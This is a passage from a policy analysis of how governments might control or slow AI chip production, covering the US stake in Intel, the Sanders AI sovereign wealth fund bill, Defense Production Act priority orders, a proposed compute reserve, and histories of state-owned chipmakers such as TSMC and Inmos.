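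Congress cannot compel the sale of TSMC, because the company is based in Taiwan and its shares exist under Taiwanese law. Congress could authorise the seizure of TSMC's Arizona plants, which are part of a planned $265 billion investment in American chipmaking according to *TSMC Aktie* (2026), but those plants depend on engineers, manufacturing know-how and packaging in Taiwan. Samsung, SK Hynix and ASML are also foreign companies that Congress cannot force into a sale. That leaves Nvidia, which has no chip factories, and Intel, which has factories and is far cheaper than Nvidia or TSMC but makes few of the world's AI processors.

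Because compensation follows market value, a takeover costs least after a crash. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, writing on Schneier on Security, propose nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic in those circumstances and splitting each firm in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, and the computing side would operate like a water or power utility, with local or regional owners. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute. The same approach would work less well for chipmakers, because Nvidia would become cheap only once demand for its products had collapsed, and the government would then have less reason to want control of them.

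### The Intel deal

The government's stake in Intel grew out of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion in grants under the act and was waiting for the rest. On 7 August Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign, after a senator questioned Tan's investments in Chinese companies. The Commerce Department soon offered to release the remaining money in return for shares, and Intel signed the deal on 22 August. Board minutes quoted by the Los Angeles Times show that the directors had wanted to renegotiate the terms, but that an official had warned of unpredictable consequences if they refused.

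Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for that date sets out the exchange. The government would pay Intel $8.87 billion and receive up to 433,323,000 shares, which Intel described as a 9.9 per cent stake at an average of $20.47 a share. This previously awarded money came from two programmes:

- $5.695 billion came from unpaid CHIPS Act grants. The government received 274,583,000 shares for it when the deal closed on 27 August.
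- $3.175 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Intel put 158,740,000 shares in escrow, which means they stay in a holding account until the conditions for release are met. The government receives them in stages, at $20 each, as it pays Intel under the programme.

If some of the Secure Enclave money is never paid, the government still gets half of the shares left in escrow without paying for them, and the other half lapse.

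The government must vote its shares as Intel's board recommends, except on proposals that would breach the agreement, stop Intel from meeting its terms or seriously damage the company's relationship with the government. The government also received a warrant, an option to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant until August 2030, but only if Intel's share of its own foundry business falls below 51 per cent. At the share price on 1 December, using it would give the government a gain of about $10 billion at the expense of other shareholders, which gives Intel a financial reason not to sell the factories.

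The government gave up most of its grant conditions in the same deal. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for 27 August, the company no longer has to reach project milestones before it receives the money. It also no longer has to give the government part of the cash its projects generate above certain thresholds or follow workforce rules beyond those in ordinary law. Intel still cannot spend the grants on dividends, share buybacks or plants outside the United States, and it still faces limits on expanding production in certain countries and on research with certain foreign entities.

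The government became Intel's largest shareholder but reduced its control over what the company builds. Under the old terms, the Commerce Department could withhold money if Intel failed to build, but it has no such power as a shareholder.

The deal may also be illegal. The CHIPS Act does not expressly allow the government to hold shares, and the Commerce Department relies on wording that lets it enter into transactions "as may be necessary". Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued the company's directors and the department in March 2026, according to The Cable's *Court challenge threatens Trump's industrial agenda*. The suit seeks to unwind the stake. Both the directors and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick have asked the court to dismiss it (Rami and Griffin, 2026, *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns*).

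A dispute from the 2008 crisis shows how hard it can be for shareholders to win a remedy. The Federal Reserve demanded almost 80 per cent of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. In 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the stake, but awarded the shareholders nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court later held that the shareholders had no right to bring the claim. Intel was not close to bankruptcy in 2025, so its shareholders may have a better case for damages.

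### The wider portfolio

By July 2026 the Trump administration had put about $26.7 billion into 30 deals, a third of it into Intel, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*. The count reached 40 companies in October, according to *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the policy, and 41 in November. Cato's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* lists 22 of the 41 deals as only announced, 15 as closed and four as partly closed.

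The Commerce Department handles the chip deals. In July 2026 it announced letters of intent with seven companies, worth a total of $874 million. They average about $125 million each, far less than the Intel deal. Lincicome (2026), in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, places the seven among more than a dozen semiconductor and quantum-computing deals that the department has based on the CHIPS Act. According to The Cable, the department's other stakes include GlobalFoundries, which makes older kinds of chip, and the quantum-computing firms PsiQuantum and Diraq.

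The legal basis for the chip stakes is weak. Roytburg found that only the Development Finance Corporation, which Congress set up to invest abroad, has clear authority to own shares. The Cable adds that the Small Business Administration and the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital have some authority. Neither source lists the Commerce Department as having any. The Senate's draft defence bill would let the Office of Strategic Capital buy stakes until 2037, but only in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries.

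The government also does a poor job of publicly accounting for its holdings. It publishes no complete list of them. Federal budget rules treat a share purchase as spending and provide little way to record a later gain, so no budget document shows the rise in the value of the Intel stake.

### The US Steel veto

Trump obtained the US Steel golden share in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Trump administration’s investments in corporate stocks raise fears of ‘crony capitalism’* (2026), US Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, to close one plant before mid-2027 or any other before mid-2035, or to cut prices below a certain level. The share also lets the government appoint one independent director.

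Later in 2025, US Steel planned to end production at an old plant in Illinois. The administration used the veto, and the plant stayed open. Lincicome sees this as politics corrupting a business decision. A supporter might say that the golden share worked as the government intended.

A similar share in a chipmaker could let the government stop the company from closing a fab, moving production abroad or selling its factories to a foreign buyer. The government could not use it to make the company build a new fab or find customers for one, because a veto only blocks what managers propose. A golden share could also limit AI chip production if its terms required consent for every expansion, but the government would need a share in each producer.

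The government got its US Steel share for nothing because Nippon Steel needed approval for its takeover. Nvidia has no takeover awaiting approval, but it needs export licences for its sales to China, and these have already given the government a way to demand part of its revenue.

### The Sanders bill

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would give the public half of every large AI company without payment. The bill would impose a tax that a company can pay only in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the Treasury. It would lose no cash or equipment, but each existing shareholder's stake would fall by half. Whenever it issued shares later, including to its staff, it would owe the Treasury an equal number. A company that underpaid would have to give up 60 per cent instead of 50.

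The bill covers chipmakers. It applies to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in receipts from certain AI businesses, including "AI computing infrastructure", which the bill defines to include semiconductors for use in an AI data centre or in training or running AI models at scale. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and Intel each sell far more than $200 million of such chips a year. Half of Nvidia alone would be worth about $1.7 trillion at early December prices. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates the whole fund's value at $7 trillion at June prices, which implies that the companies were then worth about $14 trillion together.

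It is much less clear how the bill would apply to foreign companies. Its definition does not exclude foreign corporations, but the bill provides no way to make TSMC or Samsung issue shares to the US Treasury. Its rules specific to foreign firms deal with American companies that move abroad to escape the tax.

The separation rule would be particularly hard for chip companies to follow. Within 90 days, each covered company would have to stop all business outside AI, and no company with other businesses could own it. Nvidia would have to split off its graphics chips for gamers. Intel would have to separate chips for AI data centres from chips for laptops, although both can come from the same factory. Dividing a shared factory would take longer than 90 days, even if lawyers could divide the company in that time.

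An independent commission of seven people would vote the public's shares and appoint as many directors as those shares entitled it to. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this reduced profits. The commission would therefore have much more power than the government has at Intel. With exactly half of the votes, it could block a proposal but would be one vote short of a guaranteed majority, though many private shareholders do not vote.

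The bill bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies, which limits the bill's value for AI safety. The commission could press Nvidia to slow production, but it could not use its shares to make Nvidia and AMD slow down together. If only Nvidia slowed down, AMD could take its customers. A production cap would still need a separate law.

Opponents would probably challenge the bill's tax as an uncompensated taking, and no court has ruled on a tax like it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Because the fund could not sell its shares, Sanders expects dividends to pay for its spending, though he acknowledges that many AI firms do not yet make a profit.

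### The case for the stakes, tested on Intel

Supporters argue that a government stake encourages others to invest in a strategic company by showing commitment to it, and gives taxpayers a share of any success. CSIS makes both arguments and adds that chipmakers need patient capital because their foreign competitors have state backing. Sanjay Patnaik of Brookings, quoted in The Cable, doubts that the United States would get the chipmakers' factories without government support. But grants and loans are government support too, so his point does not show that the government needs shares.

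Investors and customers did come to Intel after the deal. The Japanese investor SoftBank invested $2 billion days after news of the stake leaked. Nvidia and SpaceX announced partnerships, and in June 2026 Trump announced that Apple would work with Intel to make chips in the United States.

Lincicome sees political pressure in the same events. When Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, visited the White House in August 2025 to ask for a tariff exemption, Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed him to use Intel's factories. Apple got its exemption. Trump's announcement ten months later reportedly surprised Intel's executives, and the Apple deal was still unconfirmed in mid-August 2026.

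Both accounts may be right. Intel's foundry badly needed customers, and the administration seems to have helped find them. But the administration's influence over Apple came from its power to set tariffs, which it would have had without owning any of Intel. Owning the shares gave the government a financial reason to use that power to help one company. This could make it harder for competitors to raise money, since investors may assume that Washington will favour Intel. Despite this help, the foundry was still losing large sums in the summer of 2026.

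On 1 December 2026 the government's stake in Intel was worth about three times what the government had put in, though less than half its peak of $61.7 billion on 30 June. Cato calculated in August that Intel's market value was $268 billion higher than if the company had grown at the same rate as the chip industry. Lincicome attributes a good part of this to political favour, but accepts that Tan's plan to revive the company has had some success. Without the extra $268 billion, the stake would still have been worth more in August than the government had put in, partly because it had bought its shares below the market price. Intel's other shareholders bore the cost of that discount.

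The lack of an exit plan is a stronger objection. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, describes the new stakes as attempts to gain control without an exit strategy. By contrast, the Treasury took about 60 per cent of General Motors in 2009 and had sold its whole stake by the end of 2013, though it recovered only about $39 billion of the $49.5 billion it had put in.

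The Intel contract allows the government to sell its shares, and within two weeks of the closing Intel (2025) registered them for possible resale. But the contract barred any sale for the first year, so the government could not sell when the price peaked in June 2026. By the time the restriction ended in late August, the shares had fallen 37 per cent. The government may now sell any shares that have left escrow, through offerings to a wide range of investors, but it has no duty to sell and no target price or date. Lincicome expects it to keep the shares, because private investors would probably sell too if it sold.

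A later president could try to use the stakes for AI regulation. Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told Semafor that they could give important leverage to a president who seriously wanted to regulate the industry, according to the Cato Institute. The Intel shares would be little help, since the government must usually vote with the board and has no right to inspect the company's factories or records. A president who wanted to vote independently or inspect Intel would have to renegotiate the contract or ask Congress for a law, which could apply to Intel even if the government owned no shares.

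## Directing output without owning the factories

A government can direct chipmakers' output through priority orders, production quotas or a compute reserve without taking ownership of the companies. The United States and the European Union already have laws for priority orders, but these laws are meant to get scarce goods to important users, not to slow an industry down.

### Priority orders in the United States

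Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War. Title I of the act gives the president two main powers over companies in the United States. A priority rating makes a company fill a defence order before its other orders if it cannot deliver everything on time. An allocation order can make companies reserve a material, divert it to a new purpose or limit how much of it goes to a particular use. GAO's *Defense Production Act*, a 2025 review by Congress's auditors, explains how agencies use both.

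To rate an order, an official adds only four things to the contract: the rating level and programme, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is rated. The company must then pass the rating on to its own suppliers. A company that refuses can face a $10,000 fine, an amount Congress set in 1950 that is now about a quarter of the price of one Nvidia H100. If a rated order makes a company late for another customer, the act protects it from liability.

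Agencies placed more than 2.5 million ratings between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. The Pentagon, which rates all its procurement contracts, placed 84 per cent of these ratings, and the Commerce Department placed 13 in total. Military orders for equipment that contains chips therefore already have formal priority, although defence firms told GAO that ratings sometimes fail to reach smaller suppliers. The government issued only one allocation order in those years, for medical supplies in April 2020, and used it to make two American companies sell their imported face masks to the health department.

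A rating could put the US government ahead of Microsoft in Nvidia's queue, but it would do little to increase the number of chips, because the government could not use the act to command TSMC's fabs in Taiwan or SK Hynix's in South Korea. Ratings also become less useful when too many buyers have them. During the pandemic, more than ten companies with rated orders were trying to buy the same scarce mask fabric, and buyers of high-bandwidth memory could easily face the same problem.

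The government can try to raise output with loans, subsidies and purchase commitments under Title III of the act. From 2018 to 2024, agencies made 222 such investments worth about $3.2 billion, of which $388 million went to electronics. The total was little more than a third of the value of the Intel deal.

### Renewal and the threat against Anthropic

Most of the DPA will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. The last long renewal ran for six years, to September 2025. Congress then extended the act for four months and later, in the annual defence law, to September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The latest extension added ten weeks (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026), and President Trump signed it on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

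A House bill would renew the act until 2031 but let the president use Title I's priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The new test may restrain a president less than it seems to, because the president declares national emergencies.

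President Biden used the Defense Production Act's powers to gather information to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests, under an order that the government has since rescinded. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to go much further and use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A senior official told Axios that the act would force the company to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs (*Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026). Lawfare reported that within days the administration had apparently dropped the idea and moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead.

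The dispute never tested the law in court, but it prompted Rozenshtein (2026) to analyze what the act allows. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* distinguishes priority access to an existing product, which is well established, from the power to force new kinds of work or control distribution, which is largely untested. Companies may by default refuse a rated order for something they do not supply. An order for Nvidia's standard chips would therefore have a strong legal basis, while an order for a redesigned chip that reports its own location would be much easier to challenge.

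A president might try to ration AI chips with an allocation order under the Defense Production Act, which allows limits on how much of a resource goes to a particular use. The president would first have to find that the chips were scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. Courts have recently been sceptical when the government claims sweeping powers under vague laws, so a government that wanted to slow AI would do better to ask Congress for a law written for that purpose.

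The clearest priority rule for AI chips is outside the DPA. Since January 2026, companies that want certain export licences have had to certify that American customers come first, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Letter to the Department of Commerce on DRAM Shortages* (2026). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule but worried that Chinese orders would still draw scarce memory away from American firms.

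### Crisis powers in the European Union

The EU Chips Act of 2023 also provides for priority orders, but only in a crisis. The member states' governments must first agree, on a proposal from the European Commission, that a serious chip shortage is preventing the supply or repair of essential products in critical sectors such as energy, health and defence. The Commission can then require a chipmaker to put an order for those sectors ahead of its other contracts, at a fair price. It can also collect information from companies and buy chips on behalf of several countries.

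These orders reach fewer companies than American orders do. They apply to factories with a special status under the act and to firms that accepted the possibility of such orders when they took public money. The EU did not declare a crisis in late 2025, when a dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia disrupted supplies to European carmakers. Even in a declared crisis, the Commission could do little about AI chips, because European factories make very few of them.

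### Production quotas

Sastry and colleagues describe a "compute quota" as a legal limit on how much AI computing power the industry can produce each year. By capping the growth in compute, it might give safety research time to catch up. The limit would have to count computing power rather than the number of chips, or companies could comply by making fewer but more powerful chips.

A quota would raise the price of compute, which would most hurt users who already struggle to afford it. It also wouldn't let the government decide who gets the chips. The richest companies could outbid universities and start-ups, so a quota might concentrate advanced AI in the firms that the quota's supporters worry about most.

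The effect on profits is harder to predict. In some markets producers welcome a limit on output because it works like a legal cartel, with everyone selling less at a higher price. Sastry and colleagues doubt this would happen with AI chips. A few companies dominate the market and can already set high prices, so a further cut in sales would probably cost them more than they gained. They would then lobby against the quota for as long as it lasted. The trade association SEMI's *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026) is a similar piece of lobbying that warns four US cabinet secretaries against interventions that distort prices or capacity decisions.

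The current memory shortage suggests that some chipmakers might do well under a mild quota. Suppliers and their shareholders have benefited from it, and SK Hynix's profit margins have risen as it has moved production to high-bandwidth memory, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. However, these companies are still selling everything they can make, and a quota that left factories idle would be much worse for them.

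A quota would also discourage companies from building new capacity, since they could not sell what it produced. New fabs are slow to build, so if the government later lifted the quota when existing fabs were already full, chip output might not rise for years. SK Hynix, for example, is planning new plants in the United States and South Korea, but CSIS does not expect them to ease the memory shortage until at least late 2027.

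The delay would be shorter for some parts of the chain. A foundry could move wafers from phone chips back to AI chips if AI customers paid enough, and memory makers could switch some lines from ordinary memory to the kind AI chips use. But advanced packaging has few other users whose capacity could be redirected, and a long quota would leave the industry with much less packaging capacity than it would otherwise have built.

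### How a compute reserve would work

The compute reserve is an attempt to slow AI without these effects on investment. In the version that Sastry and colleagues outline, one government, or several together, would run it in three steps:

1. The reserve buys most or all of the leading chipmakers' newest AI chips at market value, so it does not seize anything and no court has to settle compensation. Chipmakers still get paid for every chip and still have a reason to build fabs.
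2. It stores the chips or rents them out for work that does little to advance AI, such as graphics rendering, or for lower-risk AI projects. It would need to monitor this use.
3. It reviews the evidence on risk at regular intervals, then sells chips or rents out computing time on them. It can refuse buyers it has not vetted.

The paper illustrates the last step with a review every six months. If the managers decide that AI is moving somewhat too fast for society to adapt, customers receive half of every order they placed in the previous six months. The reserve buys the other half and keeps it for at least another six months. The managers could also publish safety measures that developers and governments would have to meet before the next release.

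The US government might use the Defense Production Act to buy chips for the reserve, because AI chips are standard products and suppliers would have to fill a rated order before unrated ones. But officials are not allowed to use a rating to get more than national defence requires. They would have to argue that keeping chips away from private buyers was itself a defence need, which is very different from needing to replace ammunition.

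A government stockpile of AI chips would resemble the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which stores oil for emergencies. Unlike oil, though, stored chips soon become outdated as better and cheaper ones reach the market.

### What it would cost to hold chips back

Suppose a company orders 10,000 H100s at $40,000 each, the price Astral Codex Ten gives. The company receives 5,000, and the reserve buys the other 5,000 for $200 million.

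Suppose the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30 per cent a year, which is close to the faster of the two rates that Sastry and colleagues report. After half a year, a chip has lost about 16 per cent of its original price, since 0.7 to the power of 0.5 is about 0.84.

| | One chip | 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $40,000 | $200 million |
| Value after six months | $33,500 | $167 million |
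| Loss | $6,500 | $33 million |

The reserve could recover the loss by renting out each chip around the clock for about $1.50 an hour, plus the cost of electricity, buildings and staff. If it left the chips in a warehouse, taxpayers would bear the whole loss. A shortage could reduce the loss by keeping prices up, but the managers could not count on one.

For the whole industry, half of six months' output would be 6.5 million chips, based on the DIGITIMES forecast for 2027. Buying them at the H100's price would cost about $260 billion, nearly as much as buying all of Intel. The six-month loss would be about $42 billion. These estimates are rough because prices vary widely between chips, but a reserve on this scale would need its own funding from Congress.

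### Where the reserve falls short

The reserve would slow the growth of compute but would not remove chips already in use. The world's stock of AI computing power recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI, which is about 114 per cent every six months. If the reserve held back half of all new chips, the stock would still grow by about 57 per cent over six months.

Better algorithms could cancel out much of the delay. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Ball (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by around 400 per cent a year. At that rate, after six months developers could get the same results from about half as many new chips.

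The reserve would also add to demand for chips and probably push up their price, though Sastry and colleagues note that such a large buyer might be able to negotiate discounts. The half-and-half rule would increase demand further once customers learned to expect it. A company that wanted 10,000 chips could order 20,000, and the reserve would have to buy the other 10,000. The managers would need to base each customer's share on something else, such as past purchases.

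The reserve could also miss chips that companies design for their own use. Google and Amazon design many of their AI chips for their own data centres, so there may be no sale to intercept and no clear market price. A law could force them to sell, but the scheme would then look much more like a seizure.

The hardest problem is how much power the managers would have. They could speed up or slow down a whole field of technology, and a single decision could make or ruin a company. Sastry and colleagues compare the reserve to a central bank, which governments try to protect from party politics and commercial pressure. But a central bank usually has a measurable goal, such as 2 per cent inflation, so outsiders can see when it misses. There is no agreed measure of how fast AI should advance. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, but they would not provide one.

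### The risk that rivals build their own chips

Critics argue that compute controls push rivals to build their own supply chains, beyond the controlling government's reach. Sastry and colleagues list this "decoupling" among the risks. If half of a country's chip order were held in the United States, that country would have good reason to look for another supplier.

The best reply is that China already has this reason and is acting on it. An American reserve would not help China get the lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory it lacks. Even if a reserve held back half of Nvidia's 2026 chips, Huawei's output, as estimated by Epoch AI, would have less than 8 per cent of the computing power that Nvidia's customers received. A reserve run by several countries could also reward those that joined, because it would be their main source of advanced chips.

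This reply is weaker for countries that now buy American chips and have no serious chip industry of their own, since a reserve would give them a new reason to start one. It also weakens with time, because a reserve that outlasted China's shortage of chipmaking capacity would probably need China to agree to a matching limit.

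## Running a chip factory under state ownership

Governments in Taiwan, Britain, China, Japan and Abu Dhabi have all owned large parts of chipmakers. One of those companies, TSMC, became the world's leading foundry. Another, Japan's Rapidus, has about $15 billion of state backing and has yet to begin commercial production. Leading fabs are hard to run under any owner, and public ownership eases some problems and worsens others.

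### What the owner of a fab has to get right

A large leading-edge fab costs $20 billion to $30 billion, according to American Affairs' *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis*. The owner has to commit that money years before anyone knows what the chips will sell for. Much of it pays for machines, which cost the same whether they run or stand idle.

The Chinese foundry SMIC shows how much a chip factory's profit depends on how much of its capacity is used. Depreciation, which spreads the cost of buildings and machines over their working lives, made up about 42 per cent of SMIC's cost of sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). SMIC used 97 per cent of its capacity that quarter, and its revenue rose by $184 million from the quarter before while its cost of sales fell slightly. In 2023, when SMIC used only about 75 per cent of its capacity,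 its net profit fell by more than 60 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*.

Governments tend to start building fabs during a shortage, when voters and carmakers are complaining, and the fabs may open during a glut. Dan Kim told ChinaTalk that he saw this risk as soon as he began planning the American chip subsidies.

Small fabs are also at a disadvantage. TSMC describes operating costs as high at a mini-fab, which starts about 10,000 wafers a month, and low at a giga-fab, which starts more than 100,000. When one EUV machine breaks down, a fab with three loses a third of its capacity at that step, while a fab with thirty loses a thirtieth. Engineers at a bigger fab also learn faster because they process more wafers. TSMC has four giga-fabs, all in Taiwan. American Affairs estimates that by 2023 even Intel would have struggled to fill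 a giga-fab with its own processors.

An owner that cannot fill a fab with its own chips needs outside customers, who must hand over their designs and plan their products around the fab's delivery dates. TSMC reassures customers by never designing chips of its own. Intel does design its own chips, and potential customers fear that it would make those first or learn from their designs. Its first foundry business for outside customers opened in 2013 and closed in 2018. Foreign customers of a state-owned fab might similarly fear that officials could see their designs or move a favoured local company up the queue.

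The owner also has to keep the fab's engineers, because much of its expertise would leave with them. *Semi-Politics* (Phenomenal World, 2023) reports that TSMC benefited when Taiwanese engineers left Intel and went home between 2006 and 2008, after Intel closed a research site in California. Liang Mong-song had worked at both TSMC and Samsung before he became joint chief executive of SMIC in 2017. A state company bound by civil-service pay scales would find it very hard to hire someone like him.

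### Yield and the cost of a working chip

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A speck of dust or a badly etched line can ruin a chip, and a large chip has more room for such defects than a small one. The simplest formula is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where Y is the yield, A is the chip's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. A × D is therefore the average number of defects on each chip. If defects fall at random, the formula gives the chance that a chip has none.

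A 300-millimetre wafer has room for only about 64 AI processors of 800 square millimetres (8 square centimetres) each, because many positions near the round edge would hold only part of a chip. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, each chip has 0.8 defects on average and the yield is exp(−0.8), or 45 per cent. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the average is 2.4 and the yield drops to 9 per cent. The table includes a phone chip of 100 square millimetres for comparison and uses an illustrative cost of $20,000 per finished wafer.

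| Defects per cm² | Yield, phone chip | Yield, AI chip | Working AI chips per wafer | Cost per working AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 29 | $700 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 9% | 6 | $3,400 |

Tripling the defects makes each working AI chip about five times as expensive, but the phone chip only about a fifth more expensive. A new process can therefore be good enough for phone chips long before it is good enough for AI chips.

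A determined government could afford the extra cost. Epoch AI estimates that processor dies account for only about 14 per cent of spending on AI chip components. A fivefold increase in their cost would therefore raise total component spending by a little over half. The lost output is harder to replace, because a fab with the higher defect rate would need about five times as many wafers to make the same number of working chips.

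Actual yields are usually higher than this. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched than the formula predicts. Manufacturers also salvage many faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts. The processor in Nvidia's H100, for example, has 144 identical computing blocks, but the main version uses only 132, so Nvidia can still sell a chip with a few bad blocks.

Engineers reduce defects by running wafers, tracing each fault to a machine or a step, changing it and trying again. Once one of their fabs reaches a good yield, TSMC and Intel copy its equipment and steps exactly at their other sites. Reaching that yield takes time and many wafers, and a government cannot shorten the process much by owning the fab.

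### Soft budgets and the case for public money

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" to describe socialist factories whose managers expected the state to cover their losses. Managers in that position have less reason to control costs, turn down bad projects or please customers.

Chip fabs are especially prone to this because so much of the money is spent at the start. Suppose a government has spent $20 billion on a fab that needs another $5 billion and will then be worth $8 billion. Spending the $5 billion makes sense because the fab is useless without it, but the government still loses $17 billion on the whole project. Managers can predict that the government will pay, especially since closing the fab would eliminate jobs in a politician's district. A private company can have the same problem if its managers think the country cannot let it fail.

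The argument for public ownership starts from benefits that a fab's owner cannot charge for. If a second company could make the most advanced chips outside Taiwan, every chip buyer would gain from lower prices and a smaller risk of disruption, including those who never ordered from it. American Affairs compares this to national security, which private buyers would also underfund if it were left to them. Investors count only the fab's own profits, so they build less spare capacity than the public would want.

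Private companies have passed up important investments in chips, and governments can be impatient too. Phenomenal World traces ASML's monopoly in EUV lithography partly to the US government's decision to stop funding the research. Intel could not pay for long-term development alone, and ASML was the only company willing to continue.

Not every state owner keeps paying for more advanced chipmaking. Abu Dhabi created GlobalFoundries from the factories of the American chipmaker AMD, and the company took over IBM's chipmaking business in 2015. In 2018 GlobalFoundries abandoned its work on 7-nanometre chips because the cost was too high for the customers it expected. Its most advanced process is still 12 nanometres. Abu Dhabi wanted a return on its money, and had no army or car industry that depended on GlobalFoundries making more advanced chips.

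### Taiwan and the founding of TSMC

Taiwan's government set up TSMC in 1987 with the Dutch company Philips and private investors. Its founder, Morris Chang, also asked Intel and Texas Instruments for money, but both declined. According to SemiWiki, the government provided 48 per cent of the starting capital and Philips paid $58 million for 27.5 per cent. At the price Philips paid, the government's share would have cost about $100 million, roughly the price of a leading-edge fab at the time.

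The government held just under half of TSMC. At half, Taiwanese law would have treated the company as a state enterprise, subject to public-sector rules on hiring and purchasing. However, the state had more influence than its shares suggest. SEMI's *Oral History Interview Morris Chang* notes that Chang led ITRI, the government's industrial research institute, from 1985 to 1994, so he ran both ITRI and TSMC for seven years. TSMC also started out in an ITRI plant with ITRI engineers, which saved it several years of work.

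TSMC soon needed more money than its founders had put in. According to Cadence, its second fab was to cost $220 million, more than its initial authorised capital of $193 million. Since TSMC made no products of its own, it had to win orders from foreign chip designers, who would leave if it was late or too expensive. A soft budget, in which the state covers a company's losses, rarely lasts long under that kind of pressure.

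TSMC listed its shares in Taipei in 1994 and in New York in 1997, and Taiwan's government gradually sold most of its stake. The government now owns about 6.4 per cent, worth around $125 billion at early December 2026 prices. Its National Development Fund still has a seat on the board, according to TSMC.

TSMC is a great success for the government as a founder and investor. It is much weaker evidence of how well the government could run a chip company, because Chang and his managers ran TSMC from the beginning. TSMC also started well behind the leading American and Japanese firms and did not overtake Intel until the 2010s, when the state was already a small shareholder.

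### Britain and Inmos

Britain tried something similar in 1978, when the Labour government decided that the country needed its own maker of mass-market chips because no private British company was making them. It promised £25 million, with another £25 million to follow, to Inmos, a new company founded by one British and two American engineers. The money came through the National Enterprise Board, a state holding company. Inmos put its first factory in Colorado Springs, its design centre in Bristol and its main British factory in Newport, South Wales.

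The Conservatives, who won the 1979 election, were much less keen on the idea. They hesitated over the second £25 million, then released it in 1980 on condition that Inmos put its British factory in South Wales, which needed jobs. The company had wanted the factory near its designers in Bristol. Despite the government's reluctance, the state invested £64.5 million in Inmos shares between 1979 and 1983 and gave it £4.1 million in grants and other aid, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament.

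Inmos was good at making chips but slow to make a profit. Peter Shore, the Labour opposition's industry spokesman, told the House of Commons in June 1984 that Inmos had 70 per cent of the world market for one type of fast memory chip (Hansard, 1984). It had also designed the transputer, a processor that engineers could link together in large numbers, long before AI made that way of computing common. Inmos lost £13.8 million in 1983, according to Hansard (1984), although Shore said it had moved into profit in the last three months of the year.

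A few weeks after that debate, the government sold its 76 per cent stake in Inmos to Thorn EMI, a British electronics and music company, for £95 million. It later put its profit on the sale at £29.6 million (Hansard, 1992). The minister responsible, Norman Tebbit, told the Commons that the money would help make up for the National Enterprise Board's losses of about £118 million on four other companies (Hansard, 1984). Judging state investment by Inmos alone leaves out those losses.

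Inmos did not have a soft budget constraint and, if anything, its funding was too tight. Shore said it needed £60 million to £70 million of new investment in 1985, mostly from its own profits, but its owner, Thorn EMI, wanted to leave the business. Chip prices collapsed that year and Thorn EMI struggled. In 1989 it sold Inmos to the Franco-Italian company SGS-Thomson.

Shore had asked Tebbit to keep a golden share so that Inmos could not pass into foreign hands. Tebbit refused, saying the government did not want such a share in Thorn EMI. The Newport factory later passed through several owners before Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese parent, acquired it in 2021. In 2022, the British government ordered Nexperia to sell most of it on national security grounds. The order relied on a general law on foreign investment, which applies whether or not the state ever owned the company.

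### China's fund, SMIC and CXMT

China has spent far more than any other government on stakes in chipmakers. Its national chip investment fund, often called the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The total, about $100 billion, came from the finance ministry, state banks and state companies. Cities and provinces have also invested large sums.

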